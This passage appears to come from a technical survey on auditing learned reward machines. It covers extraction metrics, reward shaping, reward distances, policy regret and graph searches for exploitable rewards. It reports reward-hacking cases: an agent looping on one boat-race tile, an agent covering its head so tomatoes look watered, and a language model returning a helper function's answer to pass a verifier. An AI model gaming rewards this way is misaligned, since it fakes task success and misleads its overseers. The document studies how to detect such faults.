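The second column of scores comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current intersection from the network's hidden vectors. It finds the right intersection at least 91% of the time, even for models that fail the compression test on 90% or more of states. Vectors can therefore separate neatly by true state and still contain extra information about the route that changes the model's later output. If an audit relies on plots of these vectors, a split that looks redundant may be spurious.

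The random-walk model's compression precision also depends on the length of the continuations tested, falling from 100% on single next turns to 50% on full continuations.

These failures affected the models' routes. When Vafa and colleagues gave each proposed turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random valid one, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. Routes in its training data average about 40 symbols, so the replacements should disturb about a third of routes. This suggests that the model failed on most routes that contained a detour. The random-walk model still produced 74% valid routes when the chance of replacement was 75%.

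Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, compared with 0.98 for one trained on synthetic games. Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was 0.21. In most cases, its judgment of a further statement changed when the clues were replaced with an equivalent set.

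### Scoring rewards instead of valid symbols

Vafa and colleagues suspect that their core ideas extend to settings richer than finite automata, but leave this to future work. The following version for rewards is new and untested. A continuation belongs to the boundary between two prefixes if the rewards after the two prefixes differ on its last label and match on every earlier one. The true machine gives one boundary, and the network, with its outputs rounded to legal rewards, gives another. Recall is the share of the true boundary on which the network's rewards also differ, with the larger reward after the same prefix. Precision is the share of the network's boundary on which the true rewards differ in the same direction.

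Spurious states lower the compression score, and merged states lower distinction recall. Redundant states affect neither, because they never change a reward. An auditor needs both metrics. For example, the one-state Key machine treats all prefixes alike, so its compression score is perfect, but its distinction recall is 0.

The compression score is easy to calculate for a network that behaves like the waiting machine. If each label is n or t with equal probability, a prefix of at least three labels ends in w₀, w₁, w₂ or w₃ with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/8, respectively. A pair of these prefixes passes if no tested continuation separates their two states. A pair in which both prefixes contain a k always passes, because both lead to K.

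| Longest continuation tested | Score for u₀ | Average over u₀ and u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 label | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2 labels | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 3 labels | 0.34 | 0.67 |

As with the taxi routes, testing only the next step misses most of the problem. Averaging over true states also makes the problem look smaller, so each state's score is worth reporting separately.

Unlike the validity of a symbol, rewards can differ by small or large amounts. If a network stores only which of the three bands the current charge is in, a single treasure step fails to separate 32% of all pairs of charge levels. The true rewards of these pairs differ by only 0.12 on average, but the metric counts each failure as much as confusing an empty charge with a full one. Weighting each failure by the difference in true reward would correct this.

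The choice of rounding also affects the scores. Vafa and colleagues faced a similar choice. Their models give every symbol some probability, so they counted a symbol as accepted if its probability was above 1%. With a threshold of 10%, the random-walk model's compression precision fell to 0.16 and its distinction recall stayed at 1.00. With a threshold of one in a million, precision was 0.99 and recall was 0.11. Coarse rounding of rewards should have the same effect as the lower threshold, hiding spurious states and creating merged ones, so an audit should report both scores at several rounding settings.

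### How noise creates states

Noise in the rewards can make an extracted machine much larger than the true one. Suppose the Key task adds a small random amount to each treasure reward, and an episode contains 50 treasure steps after the key. All 50 rewards will differ slightly. A machine state gives only one reward on t, so a deterministic machine that reproduces this episode exactly needs at least 50 states. If the same trace occurs again with different rewards, no deterministic machine can fit both.

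*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* includes a mining task in which an agent finds equipment, collects one of two ores and sells it at a price that varies at random. On this task, the algorithm from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which looks for a machine that fits the rewards exactly, inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In a version of the task without noise, the algorithm did as well as the other methods.

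The paper's own algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward r is close enough to the machine's average output μ for that transition:

|r − μ| ≤ ε,

where ε is half the width of the widest noise range. It then looks for the smallest machine that passes. In the noisy Key example, two states are enough again. The algorithm learned an optimal policy in both of the paper's noisy tasks, the mining task and one about harvesting crops. A simpler method that replayed each trace and averaged the rewards was slower on the first task, and on the second it got stuck because the same trajectory hardly ever occurred twice.

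But a tolerance can also merge states that should stay separate. One ore sells for 0.8 to 1.2 and the other for 0.9 to 1.3, so ε is 0.2 and no single μ fits both ranges. If the second ore sold for 0.9 to 1.2, μ = 1 would fit both, and the algorithm could merge the two ores although their average prices differ. The paper assumes that such cases don't occur.

Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, use a statistical test instead. If two prefixes occur N and N′ times and a particular reward follows them with frequencies f and f′, the prefixes count as different when

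|f − f′| > √(½ ln(2/C)) · (√(1/N) + √(1/N′)),

where a smaller C makes the test stricter. One of their examples is a coffee machine that makes undrinkable coffee 10% of the time. With C = 0.05, telling a 90% chance of reward from a 100% chance takes about 740 observations of each prefix, and with fewer the test leaves them in one state. Compatibility also isn't transitive. A prefix can be compatible with two others that are incompatible with each other, in which case Dohmen and colleagues assign it to the compatible prefix with the most data.

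A trained recurrent reward model is deterministic, so noise reaches the extraction less directly, partly through the training labels. Early and colleagues swapped return labels between trajectories in the four navigation tasks. On nearly every measure, their best design did better than a network without memory trained on clean labels until the noise level reached at least 0.3, where 0.5 means that half the labels are swapped. They measured only prediction errors under noise, so it isn't known whether noisy labels also add states.

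### Labels, rare prefixes and surplus clusters

Labels that are too coarse have the same effect as noise, because an extraction that requires an exact fit may add spurious states to explain why the same trace earns different rewards. Finer labels remove this problem but can add redundant states, as the left and right labels did in the Key example.

Rare prefixes are harder to deal with because they can affect both the network and the extraction, but the counts in the alignment table help identify them. In the table for the waiting machine, w₃ appears in 2 of 81 prefixes, and it would probably be rarer in a sample of Early and colleagues' training trajectories. If a row has only a handful of prefixes, an auditor should generate more of them, since either the row or its transitions could be wrong.

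Using too many clusters mostly creates redundant states. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) assumes that different clusters represent different states, so every surplus cluster becomes an extra state until the machine is minimized. Surplus clusters can also cause errors that minimization can't repair. Sixteen clusters for the Key task, eight per true state, need 48 transitions instead of 6, and some of those will be based on very few vectors. If a single wrong transition leads from a "no key" cluster to a "key" cluster on n, the machine will reward an agent that never fetched the key.

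### Artifact or real feature

A spurious state in the extracted machine is an error relative to the true task, but it may accurately describe the network. The auditor can check by running the distinguishing trace through the network. For the waiting machine, this is a trace in which the agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there for at least four steps. If the network gives a reward on the fourth step, the error is in the reward model and the extraction reproduced it correctly. Otherwise, the extraction process probably introduced the state.

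When a network makes many small errors, one trace may not show whether they are systematic or random. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbors. To test whether random errors could explain this, they randomly corrupted valid routes at the model's own error rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were more systematic than random slips.

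The same control would work for reward models. The auditor would randomly change the true machine's rewards at the network's error rate, then repeat the extraction with the same settings. If the machines extracted this way have as many extra states as the one extracted from the network, the number of extra states is weak evidence about what the network has learned. A fault like the waiting machine's should still stand out, because it produces the same wrong reward every time the agent waits, while random errors rarely affect the same continuation twice.

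## What machine errors cost an agent

A fault in a network may still be harmless in use, if an agent that maximizes the learned reward never has a reason to act on it. Policy regret is the true return the agent loses by maximizing the learned reward instead of the true one. Let J\*(π) be the expected true return of a policy π, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. If π\* is the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the learned one, then

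regret = J\*(π\*) − J\*(π̂).

Several policies may be optimal under the learned reward. For example, every policy is optimal under a machine that always gives zero reward. When optimal policies tie, the auditor should use the one with the lowest true return.

Suppose the agent in the Key task moves without noise and can reach the treasure in 10 steps directly or in 15 by way of the key. If it fetches the key and then stays in the treasure zone until step 100, its true return is 85. The machine that ignores the key assigns a return of 85 to this route and 90 to the direct one. An agent that maximizes this machine's reward therefore goes straight to the treasure and earns no true reward. Its regret is 85, the most it could have earned, even though the machine is right on 99% of random steps.

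| Machine | What its best agent does | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates the key state | fetches the key, stays in the treasure | 85 | 0 |
| Pays 5 per treasure step with the key | fetches the key, stays in the treasure | 85 | 0 |
| Pays without the key from the 20th treasure step in a row | fetches the key, stays in the treasure | 85 | 0 |
| Pays without the key from the 4th treasure step in a row | goes straight to the treasure | 0 | 85 |
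| Uses up the key after one reward | moves back and forth between key and treasure | about 9 | about 76 |
| Ignores the key | goes straight to the treasure | 0 | 85 |

Five of the six transitions are correct in the machine that uses up the key. The sixth sends the agent back for the key after every reward. Each round trip takes about 10 steps, so the agent collects about 9 rewards instead of 85.

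Both machines wrongly reward an agent for waiting, but only one harms the agent's behavior. With three unrewarded steps, the direct route earns 87, more than the 85 for fetching the key, so the agent skips the key. With 19 unrewarded steps, the direct route earns 71, so the agent fetches the key. The drift in Early and colleagues' best Key model appears only after a long stay in the treasure zone, so it may be harmless too.

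Regret also distinguishes the machine that ignores the key from the Timer machine that switches to +1 one step early, although the two looked about equally bad on random traces. The best agent under the Timer machine enters the treasure one step too soon and loses only 1 out of a possible return of 50.

Duplicated states are harmless in any environment. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* proves this by induction on the number of steps left. Equivalent machine states give the same reward on each label and lead to equivalent states, so if their best future returns agree with k − 1 steps left, they also agree with k steps left. For random rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* shows that two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy, even if they are not isomorphic.

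### Potential-based shaping

Two machines can also give different rewards on every transition and still have the same best policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that help an agent learn faster, a practice called shaping, and traced some well-known "bugs" in it to rewards of the wrong form. The safe form uses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For a reward with memory, the state has to combine the environment state s and the machine state u:

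R′ = R + γΦ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u).

The primes on s and u mark the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In an example with the Key machine, γ = 0.9 and the potential depends only on the machine state, with Φ(u₀) = 10 and Φ(u₁) = 20.

| State and label | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ on n | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| u₀ on k | 0 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
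| u₀ on t | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| u₁ on n | 0 | 18 − 20 = −2 | −2 |
| u₁ on k | 0 | 18 − 20 = −2 | −2 |
| u₁ on t | 1 | 18 − 20 = −2 | −1 |

The step agreement is 0%. A treasure step even gives the same reward, −1, with or without the key, so an auditor comparing rewards step by step would wrongly report that the network had not learned the task. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). In an endless task, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves −10 for every policy, so their ranking does not change.

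Any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows.

Episodes that end need more care. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that the potential must be zero in terminal states. Suppose γ = 1, Φ(u₀) = 0 and Φ(u₁) = −100, and the final potential is not set to zero. Fetching the key then lowers the return by 100, more than the 85 earned from the treasure, so the best agent avoids the key. Setting the final potential to zero fixes this by adding 100 back on the last step. A machine that reads only n, k and t can't make this correction unless it counts steps.

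The earlier example of a network that outputs each treasure reward one step late is also an instance of shaping, with γ = 1 and a potential of −1 after a rewarded step and 0 otherwise. If the episode ends at the treasure, the final potential is −1 instead of 0, and this difference equals the one reward that the network never outputs.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), two reward functions give the same return on every possible trajectory exactly when they differ only by shaping with zero potential at the start and by changes on transitions that can't occur. Training a network on returns therefore doesn't penalize these differences.

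If both machines are written down, an auditor can check for shaping by solving linear equations. In the table above, the difference between learned and true reward is −1 for u₀ on n. The state doesn't change, so −0.1 Φ(u₀) = −1, which gives Φ(u₀) = 10. The row for u₁ on n gives Φ(u₁) = 20 in the same way. With these values, the equations for the other four rows also hold, so the whole difference is shaping. If the two rewards also differ in scale, the equations have one more unknown.

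The check is harder when the potential depends on the agent's position, because the labels n, k and t are then too coarse. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* suggests a remedy: training a second network as the potential and choosing an equivalent reward that is easy to read. An auditor could do this before extracting a machine, provided the potential also takes the reward model's memory as input.

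Designers already use machine states to shape rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potential by running value iteration, a standard planning method, on the machine alone, so the agent gets some reward for progress toward finishing the task. When the labels are noisy, Parac and colleagues instead base the potential on the agent's probabilities for the machine states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combining a potential over machine states with the environment state. A shaped reward that an auditor finds may therefore be deliberate.

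### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Several distances between reward functions remove shaping before comparing them. They also avoid training an agent, which is slow and can mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward looks bad if training fails, and that a bad reward can look good. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and seems fine until A becomes unreachable, when it goes to C, the worst option.

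Their own distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Any potential cancels out of this expression. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores scale and constant shifts. The result lies between 0 and 1.

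Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K is large if the best policies often use transitions that are rare in the test set. This limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ equal to 1, the factor is 1,600. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the limit is informative only for distances below about 0.06.

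EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong on these transitions. To address this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment.

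Shaping caused a large false alarm in one of their experiments, a navigation task with bouncing balls. Plain correlation without any adjustment put a shaped version of the true reward at a distance of 0.642 from the original, while EPIC and DARD both gave 0. Agents trained on the shaped version had an average return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for agents trained on the original. In a second task, with a robot arm, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although agents trained on the preference reward had a return of 33 and agents trained on the regression reward had 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, but it works poorly where neighboring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise.

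*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of distances that ignore shaping, scale, and how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes when the average is unchanged. For example, one reward may give 1 for a lucky outcome and 0 for an unlucky one, while another gives the average for both. Any policy has the same expected return under the two rewards.

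| Distance | Removes | Proven link to regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | shaping, scale, constant shifts | upper limit only |
| DARD | shaping, scale, constant shifts | none |
| STARC | shaping, scale, shifts of reward between outcomes of one action | upper and lower limits |

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It bounds regret, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns. Skalse and colleagues argue that people care about this relative measure, since a loss of 1 is serious if the best and worst returns differ by only 1. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

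### A worked case

Suppose the Key task has only two actions, fetching the key (k) and stepping on the treasure (t), and the machine state is the only state. Skalse and colleagues' simplest adjustment picks any fixed policy and calculates its value V(s), the discounted return from state s. In an environment without randomness, it then replaces each reward with

R(s, a) − V(s) + γV(s′).

Suppose the fixed policy always chooses k, and γ = 0.9. Under the true reward and under the machine that ignores the key, this policy gets no reward, so V is 0 and the adjustment doesn't change the rewards. Under the shaped rewards from the table above, V(u₀) = −10 and V(u₁) = −20, so the adjusted reward for k in u₀ is 8 + 10 − 18 = 0.

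| Reward | k in u₀ | t in u₀ | k in u₁ | t in u₁ | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped, before adjustment | 8 | −1 | −2 | −1 | |
| Shaped, after adjustment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |

The last column gives the Euclidean distance between the adjusted rows after each is divided by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). For the machine that ignores the key, this is the distance between (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). The largest possible distance is 2, between a reward and its negative.

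The theorems tie distance to regret only up to constant factors, so a distance of 0.77 doesn't translate directly into a loss. In this small task, the best true policy earns 9 and the best agent under the wrong machine earns 0, so the regret is 100% of the range. In the robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at about 0.9, although the exact value is 0. They attribute this to noise, which always adds to the estimate. An auditor who estimates distances from samples should include such a copy as a control.

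### What changes for rewards with memory

All three distances are defined for rewards that depend only on s, a and s′. To apply them to reward machines, an auditor has to include both machines' memories in the state, giving (s, u\*, û), where u\* is the true machine's state and û is the extracted machine's. Both rewards then depend only on this larger state, the action and the next state. For the machine that uses up the key, three combinations of memories are reachable: the key is in neither machine's memory, in both, or only in the true machine's. This construction follows from the definitions, but it is untested.

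EPIC is a poor fit here because pairing random states would include steps where the agent loses the key, which can't happen in any trace. DARD has a milder version of the same problem. If the agent has no key before or after a step, one of DARD's correction terms can still pair the state reached by fetching the key with a state reached without fetching it. STARC's adjustment needs only real continuations under one fixed policy, so an auditor could run the true machine and the network on the same trajectories.

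The proofs for STARC assume a finite number of states, so they cover an extracted machine but not a network's hidden vector. A distance calculated with the extracted machine therefore describes the network only to the extent that the machine matches it. The proofs also assume a discounted task that never ends, so a 100-step episode needs the step number in the state and a final state with zero reward.

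### Agents trained on learned rewards

Early and colleagues measured how reward errors affect agents' performance by training agents on the learned rewards. Their LSTM sits between the agent and the environment. At each step it updates its hidden state, outputs a reward, and passes both to the agent along with the environment state, so the agent has the memory that its reward depends on. They trained agents for 400 episodes on the navigation tasks and 800 on Lunar Lander, then scored the agents' trajectories with the true reward function.

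The agents trained on learned rewards were compared with two control groups that received the true reward, only one of which also received the true hidden state. The control agents without the hidden state did poorly, as expected. Among the learned rewards, those from the skip-connection design produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents did better than the control agents given both the true reward and hidden state.

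The Lunar Lander return has four components, which show where the agents differed.

| Component | What it pays for | Result with learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pad | 1 per step on the pad, before the switch | all designs reach the maximum of 49, the Embedding Space LSTM much later |
| No contact | 1 per step with both legs off the ground, after the switch | large differences between designs |
| Hover | 1 per step in the target zone, after the switch | peaks at about 200 with the skip connection, almost always 0 with the others |
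| Shaping | up to 0.2 per step for slow, steady flight near the target height | little difference |

The last component directly rewards being in a good state, so it is not potential-based shaping, despite its name. The skip-connection agents beat the agents with the true reward on all four components, most clearly on hovering. Reward error would not have predicted the gap between designs. The plain Instance Space LSTM's mean squared reward error was only about a quarter higher than the skip-connection design's, yet its agents almost never hovered.

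No policy can earn more true reward than the optimal policy, so the agents trained on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum. They may have hovered too little, since up to 450 steps remain after 50 steps on the pad, and even the best group hovered for fewer than half of them.

Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states are easier for an agent to use. The scale of the numbers may be part of the reason. In Timer and Lunar Lander, the true hidden state is a raw count that reaches 100 or 50, much larger than the position coordinates next to it, while an LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1. In the other three tasks, the true hidden state never exceeds 1, and the learned rewards did not beat the true reward. Retraining the control agents with the count divided by its maximum would test this.

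The learned Lunar Lander reward also differs from the true one. It is higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where the lander is less likely to drop out, slightly negative near the edges of the environment, and intermediate along a funnel that leads up from the pad. Early and colleagues say these deviations could be seen as improvements. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better or worse initial estimates of its future return, which is one reason different rewards for the same task can train agents differently. The deviations are probably not pure shaping, but they may help in a similar way.

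The comparison also favors the learned reward. Early and colleagues trained the Lunar Lander reward models on 9,762 trajectories collected while other agents learned from the true reward. The models could therefore learn where successful landers fly, while each control agent had to discover this in its own 800 episodes. The published curves show medians and interquartile ranges, so the worst two of the ten agents in a group could fail completely without changing either.

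### The true machine as a target

These results are evidence against treating closeness to the true machine as the only goal. Many machines besides the true one give zero regret, and some of them train better agents. Removing shaping and scale before the comparison doesn't fully solve this problem. The comparison would still count the extra reward in the upper half of the hover zone as an error, although an agent that prefers the upper half loses no true reward.

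Agent performance depends on the environment and on how well the agent optimizes, so it is not a safe replacement. For example, the Key machine that gives reward without the key from the twentieth treasure step has a regret of 0 as long as fetching the key and reaching the treasure takes 15 steps. If someone moved the key so that this took 30 steps, the route via the key would earn 70 and the direct route 71, and the regret would rise from 0 to 70 without any change in the machine. An auditor who knows that the environment will stay the same can accept this machine based on its regret. If the layout may change, the wrong transition needs correcting, even though no agent has yet had a reason to use it.

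## Searching for exploitable rewards in benchmark tasks

A learned reward function can reward the wrong behavior because of a learning fault, where the learned machine rewards something that the true machine does not, or a design fault, where the true machine itself rewards something that its designer did not intend. Comparing the two machines can reveal only learning faults, because a network that perfectly copies the true machine, including its design faults, gives the same rewards on every trace.

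*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a boat race with a faulty reward. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can collect just as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile. Over 100 steps it enters the tile 50 times and earns 150, ignoring any per-step penalty, without completing a lap. A one-state reward machine describes this reward exactly. A network that learned this reward would have perfect structure and trace scores and zero policy regret.

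To measure such faults, Leike and colleagues gave each environment a performance function that the agent never sees. In the boat race, this function counts net clockwise progress around the track. They trained two standard deep learning agents, which learned to earn high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden function wherever it differed from that reward.

Design faults can also occur in the labels. In another of their environments, the agent gets a reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes all of them look watered. The true machine and the learned machine would receive the same false labels, so comparing them could not reveal the problem.

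Larger systems have both faults. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a language model to write programs that a verifier checks against a formal specification, and it describes a design fault. Some specifications came with a helper function that already contained the answer, and the model could earn the full reward by returning it. The verifier worked correctly, but those specifications were too weak. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies something closer to a learning fault. Before any training, it measures how far several deliberately degraded verifiers depart from an exact known truth on a grid of generated test cases. An audit that compares an extracted machine with the true machine also measures departure from a known truth.

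### The combined graph

To search for learning faults, an auditor can combine the environment and both machines in one graph:

1. Make a node for each environment state and an arrow for each possible move, with the event label that the move produces.
2. Add the states of both machines to each node, giving (s, u\*, û), where u\* is the true machine's state and û the extracted machine's. Each arrow now has a true reward r\* and a learned reward r̂.
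3. Follow the arrows from the start node and delete every node they never reach.
4. Find the path with the highest learned return for the length of an episode, and add up its true rewards. If several paths tie, take the one with the lowest true return.
5. Find the path with the largest surplus, which is the sum of r̂ − r\* over its steps.
6. If episodes are very long or never end, look for loops that pay repeatedly.

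Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that combining an environment with one reward machine gives an ordinary Markov decision process. Adding the second machine's state doesn't change this, so standard planning methods work on the combined graph.

The auditor should build the graph by running the simulator, because a graph drawn from the designer's map would leave out the simulator's bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats exploiting such bugs and exploiting flawed reward signals as major kinds of reward hacking, and notes that the boundary between them is fuzzy.

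Step 4 doesn't require trying every path. Let V_k(x) be the highest learned return available from node x with k steps left. Then V₀(x) = 0 and

V_k(x) = max over arrows x → x′ of [ r̂(x → x′) + V_{k−1}(x′) ].

For the Key task, the auditor could divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid with six key cells and six treasure cells. The extracted waiting machine, which gives reward without the key from the fourth consecutive step in the treasure cells onward, has five states and the true machine has two, so the graph could have up to 1,000 nodes. At most 206 are reachable, because the extracted machine is in its key state only when the true machine is, and it counts waiting steps only in the treasure cells. With four moves per node, searching a 100-step episode takes about 82,000 small calculations.

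The grid only approximates the real positions, so the auditor should replay any suspicious path in the simulator. If moves are random, the calculation must use the expected value over possible next states instead of the value of a single next state, and the result is a policy instead of a path.

### The waiting machine in a 100-step episode

Suppose the agent can reach the treasure at step 6 directly or at step 14 by way of the key. On the direct route, the waiting machine gives a reward of 0 on steps 6, 7 and 8, then 1 on every step from 9 to 100.

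| Route | First learned reward | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the treasure, then wait | step 9 | 92 | 0 |
| Key first, then treasure | step 14 | 87 | 87 |

Step 4 of the search therefore outputs the shortcut and its true return, which is 0. The agent's regret is 87, the highest true return it could have achieved.

If the machine instead started giving reward at the m-th consecutive treasure step, the shortcut would have a learned return of 96 − m. This is higher than the proper route's return for m up to 8 and equal to it at m = 9. For m = 20, the shortcut's return is only 76, so the path with the highest learned return includes fetching the key, and step 4 finds nothing wrong. Step 5 still finds the shortcut, because the shortcut's surplus is 76 and the proper route's is 0. An agent that learns by trial and error might settle for the shortcut if it happens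 to find the treasure before the key.

Shaping complicates the surplus search, since it changes the reward on harmless paths as well. The auditor should remove any shaping before step 5.

### Loops that pay repeatedly

If the episode has no end, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating any loop whose total reward is positive. The auditor can find such loops with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which calculates shortest paths in graphs where arrows can have negative lengths and detects loops whose total length is negative. The auditor sets each arrow's length to the negative of its reward, so a loop with negative total length has positive total reward. If no reward is negative, Tarjan's algorithm is an easier way to find these loops. It divides the graph into groups of nodes that can all reach one another, and every arrow with positive reward inside a group belongs to a loop with positive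 total reward.

Karp's algorithm finds the loop with the best average reward per step. Let D_k(v) be the highest total reward of any path with exactly k steps from the start to node v, and let n be the number of nodes. The best average is

max over v of min over k < n of (D_n(v) − D_k(v)) / (n − k),

where the calculation skips path lengths that cannot reach v.

A loop that gives repeated reward can be intentional. In an endless version of OfficeWorld's patrol task, the agent visits A, B, C and D in order and gets a reward of 1 at D, after which the reward machine returns to its start state. The agent can collect this reward forever, which is the purpose of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues explicitly allow machines without terminal states for tasks that never end.

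To separate legitimate loops from faults, the auditor can run the same algorithms on the surplus r̂ − r\*, which totals 0 over the patrol loop. Suppose, however, that a learned patrol machine does not reset after D and stays in the state where reaching D is rewarded. The agent could then repeatedly step off D and back onto it, receiving a learned reward of 1 every two steps and no true reward, for a surplus of 1 per loop. If a full patrol takes 40 steps, this loop gives 20 times as much learned reward per step as the patrol.

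Undiscounted potential-based shaping does not affect the loop search, because the potential returns to its starting value at the end of every loop. Leike and colleagues use the same idea to explain the boat race. Stepping back and forth returns the agent to the same place with 3 more points, a gain that such shaping cannot produce.

In the boat race, the surplus is zero on every loop if the network has learned the written reward, so the auditor needs a separate description of what the designer wanted. This could be a machine that gives reward for an arrow tile only if it is the next one on the track. If the auditor treats the written machine as the learned one and this new machine as the true one, the same search finds the back-and-forth loop. Average reward alone wouldn't reveal the loop, because it and proper laps both earn 1.5 per step.

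Averages also hide the fault in the waiting machine, which gives a reward of 1 per step in the treasure zone with or without the key. The shortcut yields more reward only because its rewards begin five steps earlier, so short episodes also require the path search.

### Checking a reward against stated requirements

Writing a complete second machine is a lot of work, and its author may repeat the original mistake. In *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018), the designer writes the reward as a set of state machines and, instead of a second machine, a list of requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program called UPPAAL checks every state of the model. If a requirement fails, UPPAAL gives a counterexample, and the designer corrects the reward and tries again. Once all the requirements hold, a second tool, LARVA, turns the machines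 into a monitor that runs alongside the agent and supplies its rewards.

Mallozzi and colleagues tested this on a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their reward consisted of six machines with 21 states in total, covering goals such as staying in the middle of the road, keeping to 100 km/h and avoiding damage. One requirement was

AG(straight road ∧ target speed − speed > 10 ⇒ speed reward < 0),

where AG means "in every state of every possible run". They report that the checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward functions.

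Another requirement is meant to check that the total reward is positive when the car is in the center of the road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. The printed formula adds the condition that the car is more than 10 km/h below the target. If the formula's speed error is the absolute difference between actual and target speed, these conditions can never hold together, so any reward passes. This may be only a misprint, but an auditor should always confirm that a requirement's conditions can occur.

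After the checks, they trained agents on this reward and on an existing benchmark reward until each agent had completed 20 laps. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| | Benchmark, alone | MOVEMO, alone | Benchmark, with opponents | MOVEMO, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| Time in the center | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
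| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Agents trained faster with the new reward, but they got stuck more often when other cars were on the track. The two rewards also differ in content, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. A fairer test would compare the same reward machines before and after the designer corrected them.

For the waiting machine, it would be enough to require that the reward be 0 until the agent has visited the key zone. The counterexample is four treasure steps in a row. An auditor can write this requirement without knowing the rest of the true machine.

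The two published TORCS requirements concern the reward at a single moment, so they cannot catch the boat race's fault. Each reward in the boat race follows a legitimate-looking event, and only the repetition is wrong. Mallozzi and colleagues themselves cite CoastRunners, the video game the boat race is based on, in which an agent kept hitting targets without finishing. A better requirement would be for every loop that earns reward to include all the arrow tiles. To check it, the auditor can delete one tile from the graph at a time and search the rest for a loop that still earns reward.

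MOVEMO also models the environment more loosely than the combined graph does. It lets each signal, such as speed or road position, take any of a set of evenly spaced values within a range. The check therefore covers combinations that the car may never reach, and it can miss errors that occur only between those values.

### Documented flaws in benchmark tasks

A limited search found no published exploit of a reward machine in OfficeWorld or CraftWorld. Researchers have documented other flaws in these tasks, including nondeterminism that Hsiung and colleagues had to remove from CraftWorld machines.

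In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) found that a network with no memory did as well on OfficeWorld's coffee task as networks with several kinds of memory, because the shortest path to the office already crosses the coffee tile. All the networks also received an optimal trajectory every tenth episode, which made learning easier. An agent trained on a machine that ignores the coffee could therefore fetch it by accident and have zero regret. The path with the highest learned return would not reveal the error either, but the surplus search would find a longer path that reaches the office without coffee.

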